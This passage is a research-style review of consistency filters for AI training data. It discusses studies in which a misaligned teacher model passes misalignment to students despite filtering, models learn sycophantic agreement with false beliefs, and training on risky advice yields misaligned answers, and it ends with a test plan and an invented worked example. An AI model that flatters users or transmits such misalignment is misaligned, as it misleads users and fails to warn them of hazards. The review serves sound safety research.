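The model's own answers are one clue to whether a dropped demonstration is wrong or the task is too hard for the model. If a demonstration gives 8 as the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, and nine of ten samples give 6, the demonstration is probably wrong. If the samples scatter over many answers, the model probably can't do the task, and its disagreement is weak evidence that the label is wrong. But a model with a misconception also converges on one answer, so agreement among the samples only helps decide which examples to check first.

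The developer can also explain the danger to the model without revealing the response. In the painkiller case, a note might say that the question could come from someone at risk. If the model then reproduces the demonstration in eight of ten samples instead of one, it probably could respond well but had missed the warning sign, so the demonstration is worth keeping. A second note pointing the other way, such as one saying that the user is a pharmacist checking a label, tests whether the model follows any hint. If the model accepts a response that ignores the risk just as readily, the first result is weak evidence. This test is only a suggestion, adapted from the guided sampling that Ding and colleagues used in mathematics.

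A developer could also fit simple rules to predict which examples the filter drops, much as Oesterling and colleagues did for raters. Random labelling mistakes would show little pattern, while dropped examples of a hazard would form a cluster of similar prompts. Raters who misread the task also produce a pattern, so someone still has to read the examples in each cluster.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that sorts a consistency filter's rejects into wrong and rare examples and counts them. A developer can do this on a small scale by having experts read a random sample of the rejects. In the ten-sample case above, hazard demonstrations make up about 9% of the rejects, so a sample of 50 would include at least one 99% of the time. A sample of 50 from the unfiltered data would include one only about 39% of the time.

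## How can a consistency filter be designed and tested so that it does less harm?

A consistency filter does less harm if a low score sends an example for different handling instead of deleting it. The score can't separate a wrong label from a rare hazard or a task beyond the model's ability, so the developer also has to consider who wrote the response and what it is about. One possible scheme is:

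| Example | Handling |
|---|---|
| High score, ordinary topic | Train on it, and have people check a random sample |
| High score, topic where the model has a known fault | Take the label from an outside check, or from a prompt without the cue that triggers the fault |
| Low score, response written by an expert | Keep it unless a reader finds a mistake |
| Low score, response written by the model | Send it to a person if the topic is rare or dangerous, and otherwise leave it out |
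| Long response with one bad step | Keep the response but do not train on that step |

The experiments below test parts of this scheme, mostly on data other than alignment data.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used Internal Coherence Maximization to predict how most people in each of 13 countries would answer survey questions. The method labelled the answers without human help, and the labelled answers then served as examples in a chat model's prompt. For the three countries with the lowest accuracy, the researchers fixed the least certain label to the true answer and ran the method again. They did this once in each of four splits of the data, so each country needed four true labels.

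The table shows how the chat model's accuracy on held-out questions depended on which questions received true labels. Active learning here means picking the question the prompted chat model was least confident about.

| Country | Least certain label | Random question | Active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 70% | 42% | 37% |
| Britain | 76% | 61% | 72% |
| Indonesia | 61% | 54% | 54% |

The paper's headline figure is a 33% gain for Nigeria, but it is unclear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. The text describes a jump of more than thirty points from a "roughly even baseline", which would end above 80%, but the table gives 70%. Nigeria either started near 37% and gained 33 points, or started near 53% and gained about 17 points, a relative increase of 33%. The other ten countries showed no significant change.

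The experiment used one random seed, and fixing a single label can lead the search to a quite different set of labels, so some of the gain may be luck. The paper also calls these runs simulations, which suggests that the human labels came from existing survey results rather than from new answers collected on request. The labels served as examples in a prompt, so the gains may not carry over to fine-tuning. The result modestly supports spending human effort on uncertain cases when a model has poor information about a group.

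Reviewers who see only low-scoring examples will never find the model's confident mistakes, so a developer should reserve part of the labelling budget for a random sample of high-scoring examples. If reviewers check 60 of these and find no errors, the true error rate among high-scoring examples is probably below 5%, because a 5% rate would produce at least one error in 60 about 95% of the time. An error rate near 5% may still be too high for a serious hazard.

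### Letting votes propose and an outside check decide

Outside checks often take a lot of resources. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer by checking only one answer per problem. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model writes eight responses to a problem, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. Other software then translates the problem and the candidate into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and looks for a proof. If it finds one, responses with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

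A failed search does not show that the answer is wrong, because the translation or the search may be at fault. Rewarding the majority anyway would be ordinary voting. Giving every response 0 would teach the model nothing. The researchers instead use a fallback called ResZero:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(z_i - \bar z) + c\,\alpha^2 & \text{if response } i \text{ gives a minority answer} \\ -c\,\alpha + c\,\alpha^2 & \text{if it gives the majority answer} \end{cases}$$

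Here $\alpha$ is the majority's share of the responses, $z_i$ is the share of the other minority responses that agree with response $i$, $\bar z$ is the average of $z_i$ over the minority responses, and $c$ is 0.01. The rewards in each group add up to zero.

Suppose the eight answers split 4–2–1–1 and Lean proves none of them. The four majority responses each get a reward of −0.0025, the two runner-up responses each get about +0.086, and the two lone answers each get −0.081. At this setting, the rewards mainly promote the runner-up, which is also unproved, although the paper describes them as penalising the unproved majority. If all eight responses agree, every reward is zero, so ResZero neither reinforces nor corrects a unanimous mistake.

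The table compares average scores on nine tests of mathematics, coding and general ability.

| Reward when Lean finds no proof | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Nothing | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Majority answer | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| *For comparison: majority voting without Lean* | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| *For comparison: true answers* | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

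ResZero roughly matched training on true answers. But the third and fourth rows should have the same scores, because if the majority answer earns 1 whether or not Lean proves it, the method is plain majority voting. The scores differ by 4 points on one model and 7 on another. The paper attributes the gap to reinforcing false consensus, but that can't be the reason if the rewards are identical. The gap must come from chance differences between training runs or from a difference in set-up that the paper does not describe. Either way, ResZero's average lead of 1.3 points over giving no reward is uncertain.

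The check also makes mistakes, mainly in the translation into Lean. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, and it accepted 88.0% of the correct answers. A language model acting as judge was more lenient. It accepted 96.1% of the correct answers, but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were correct. If the correct answers that Lean fails to prove are mostly to hard problems, this check will disproportionately remove hard cases, as a consistency filter does.

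Answers to questions of conduct can rarely be proved, but a person or an independent judge could still review one majority answer per prompt instead of ten responses. A developer who filters a fixed dataset also doesn't need a fallback reward, because they can hold unverified examples until a person reviews them.

### Masking the faulty step

A long response can be mostly sound and still fail. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, worked with records of a coding agent trying to fix software bugs, half of which ended in a working fix. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet to mark the harmful steps in the failed attempts. The model in training could still read those steps as context, but they did not count towards its loss:

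$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t w_t \sum_j \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,j} \mid \text{everything before it})$$

Here $a_{t,j}$ is token $j$ of step $t$, and $w_t$ is 0 for a harmful step and 1 for any other. The model can therefore learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it.

The table shows the share of bugs that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

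| Training data | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed attempts | 27.7% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful attempts | 30.9% |
| Both, with harmful steps masked in the failed attempts | 32.2% |
| Both, with harmful steps masked in all attempts | 29.4% |

Discarding the failed attempts gained 2.4 points over using everything, and masking gained 3.7. Changing the training seed alone can shift the result by about 1.1 points, so a single comparison showing a 1.3-point advantage for masking is weak evidence. A repeat with several training runs on failed attempts alone is stronger evidence that masking helps, since masking raised the share from 28.5% to 29.7%.

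On 444 human-labelled steps, the critic caught only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged as harmful were not. Masking the steps it flagged in successful attempts seems to have done damage, probably because a passing test was better evidence than the critic's classification.

In alignment data, a developer could mask one flattering sentence in an otherwise good answer. The developer should not use the consistency score to choose that sentence, because in a demonstration of a rare refusal, the sentence the model is least likely to reproduce may be the refusal.

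Failed examples can do far more damage than they did here. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) trained GLM-4.6, a large open model, on the model's own attempts at chains of software changes. GLM-4.6 also acted as the filter, comparing each attempt with the change that developers had made and requiring a score of at least 0.8. Its result on SWE-bench rose slightly with the filter, from 60.8% to 61.8%, but fell to 9.0% without it. Its average score over five tests rose from 0.405 to 0.421 with the filter and fell to 0.205 without it.

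The results may differ from those of the JetBrains experiment by Slinko and colleagues because the models started at different skill levels. The Qwen model could fix few bugs, so it learned something even from a stronger agent's failures, whereas GLM-4.6 already fixed most of them and had more skill to lose. The GLM-4.6 result supports filtering against an outside reference, but it provides little evidence about filtering by agreement, because the judge could see the correct change.

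### How much can any filter change?

In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven traits from a model by filtering out the training examples that seemed to cause them. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on about 25,000 examples and ranked the examples by their likely influence on each trait. One ranking came from a language-model judge, and others from the network's activations or gradients. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again.

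For most traits, this worked no better than removing random examples. For instance, only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases telling users that their feelings are valid, yet removing the top 10% did not reduce this trait. Deleting every bold marker from the data did not make the model use bold text in fewer answers. Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the traits, including a politically liberal lean.

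Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned these traits as part of an assistant's character, and that almost any assistant data brings them out. The main exception was refusal of harmful requests. Removing the relevant examples reduced refusals, and adding them to the coding data restored them. This suggests that a consistency filter could easily delete the examples that teach a model to refuse, but that deleting flattering examples would not remove flattery the model learned earlier. The evidence comes from one model and a small training run.

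The same methods worked when the cause was a known batch of bad data. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, and the trained model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing a random half of the data lowered this rate to 13.9%. Removing the 6,000 examples the judge chose, which included 97% of the bad ones, lowered it to zero.

Filtering text can also fail when the problem is in the model that supplies the training signal. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a well-behaved student with a misaligned teacher. The student wrote its own responses to harmless prompts, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given each token. Before every update, another model removed misaligned responses, keeping 80–85% of the total. After three epochs, the student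 was as misaligned as one trained without the filter.

Ordinary fine-tuning also passed on the misalignment. A Llama student's misalignment rate rose from 6.7% to 57.6% after it trained on a misaligned teacher's responses, even though a filter had removed visible misconduct from them. The rate rose to 25.6% when the student trained on the teacher's solutions to mathematics problems instead. An aligned teacher repaired misaligned students with every kind of data the researchers tried. In self-training, the teacher and the student start as the same model, so choosing a cleaner source of labels may matter more than choosing among the faulty model's outputs.

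*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) reports more success with a filter that first predicts the effects of training on a dataset. A language model reads part of the data, and a statistical model combines its ratings with other information to estimate the risk of each of 16 faults, such as sycophancy. A classifier then uses the forecast to select examples to drop, and the process repeats until no forecast risk exceeds the level expected from harmless data.

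When sycophantic business advice made up 10% of a chat dataset, training with the filter added 26% less misalignment to one model and 59% less to another, measured by how often the models picked the misaligned option in multiple-choice questions. On the ordinary chat data, the filter removed 244 of 1,000 examples, and the researchers compared this with removing 244 at random. The table shows the misalignment that training added, in percentage points.

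| Model | No filter | Forecast-based filter | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

The effects are small, and on GPT-4.1 removing examples at random did better than the filter. In automated conversations of up to 30 turns, where another model looked for bad behaviour, the filter showed no clear advantage over leaving the data alone. Together, these studies suggest that filters work much better on an identifiable batch of bad examples than on a habit the model already has.

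### A test that a small team can run

The GPT-4.1 result shows why a filter needs a random subset of equal size as a control. Without one, the team would credit the filter with an improvement that random deletion exceeded. A fuller test trains five versions of the same model:

| Version | Training data | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | Majority answers to all prompts | Whether filtering is worth doing |
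| Random subset | Majority answers to a random set of prompts, as many as the filter keeps | Whether the score chooses better than chance |
| One-sample self-training | One random response to each prompt in the random subset | What training on the model's own outputs does without a vote or a filter |
| Outside-check filter | The same number of majority answers, all approved by an outside check | What the model's agreement with itself misses |
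| Consistency filter | Majority answers that reach the threshold | |

The one-sample version guards against mistaking an effect of self-training for an effect of selection, the problem that Africa and Mani encountered. This version matters less if people wrote the responses.

1. Before seeing any results, decide which losses would rule the filter out, such as a 5-point rise in sycophancy.
2. Have people tag each prompt by topic and hazard, then report the share that the filter keeps in each group. This requires no training and may be enough to reject a threshold or to justify a separate one for a rare class.
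3. Have people label a sample of answers from each score band, and plot the rate of misconduct against the score. If the line rises, the filter will concentrate misconduct. If it is flat but behaviour changes after training, something other than the score is probably responsible.
4. Train each version with at least three random seeds and the same number of updates, so that a smaller dataset does not also mean less training.
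5. Test every version on new examples of the rare hazards and on prompts where the user is wrong. Include prompts where the user is right, because a model that always disagrees would otherwise look honest.
6. Test harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and general ability, since a damaged model can look safe.

A team that recomputes the labels during training should watch for the model collapse step. If the filter greatly changes the mix of topics, comparing the filtered data with a second random subset that has the same mix would show whether the score adds anything beyond that change.

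The test sets need to be large enough to detect differences between versions. With 200 prompts, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 5 points. A difference of less than 10 points could then easily be chance, though using the same prompts for every version and running several seeds can reduce the noise.

### A worked example

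The numbers in this example are invented. A team has 4,000 prompts about household chores and samples ten responses to each. It plans to keep a prompt if at least eight responses agree. The filter keeps 2,890 of 3,400 everyday prompts (85%) and 400 of 500 prompts where the user states a false belief (80%). The other 100 prompts contain a hidden danger, such as a plan to clean a bath with both bleach and ammonia, and the filter keeps 15 of them (15%). In total, it keeps 3,305 prompts (83%).

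People then label 40 majority answers from each score band among the false-belief prompts.

| Consistency score | Prompts | Sycophantic answers in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 40 | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| 0.6–0.7 | 60 | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| 0.8–0.9 | 160 | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| 1.0 | 240 | 24 of 40 (60%) |

Misconduct rises with the score. Weighting each band by its number of prompts, the team estimates that 242 of the 500 answers (48%) are sycophantic, as are 216 of the 400 (54%) that the filter keeps. The team could stop here, but it trains all five versions to see how much this matters. It tests them on 400 new false beliefs and 200 new hazards, and averages the results over three seeds.

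| Version | Good everyday answers | Agrees with a false belief | Warns of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71% | 46% | 52% |
| No filter | 76% | 48% | 52% |
| Random subset | 76% | 47% | 51% |
| One-sample self-training | 72% | 46% | 52% |
| Outside-check filter | 77% | 25% | 62% |
| Consistency filter | 77% | 56% | 38% |

The consistency filter ties for the best score on everyday questions, so a team that tested only those would adopt it. But its lead over the random subset on those questions is one point, which is within the variation between seeds. The model trained on the filtered data also agrees with false beliefs 9 points more often than the model trained on the random subset, and warns of hazards 13 points less often. One-sample self-training changed almost nothing, so training on the model's own outputs does not explain the harm.

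The team sends the 85 rejected hazard prompts to a safety expert, who writes the warnings by hand. For the false-belief prompts, it switches to bias-augmented consistency training, which trains the model on its own answers to the same prompts with the user's opinion removed. People check a sample of those answers before the team trains again.
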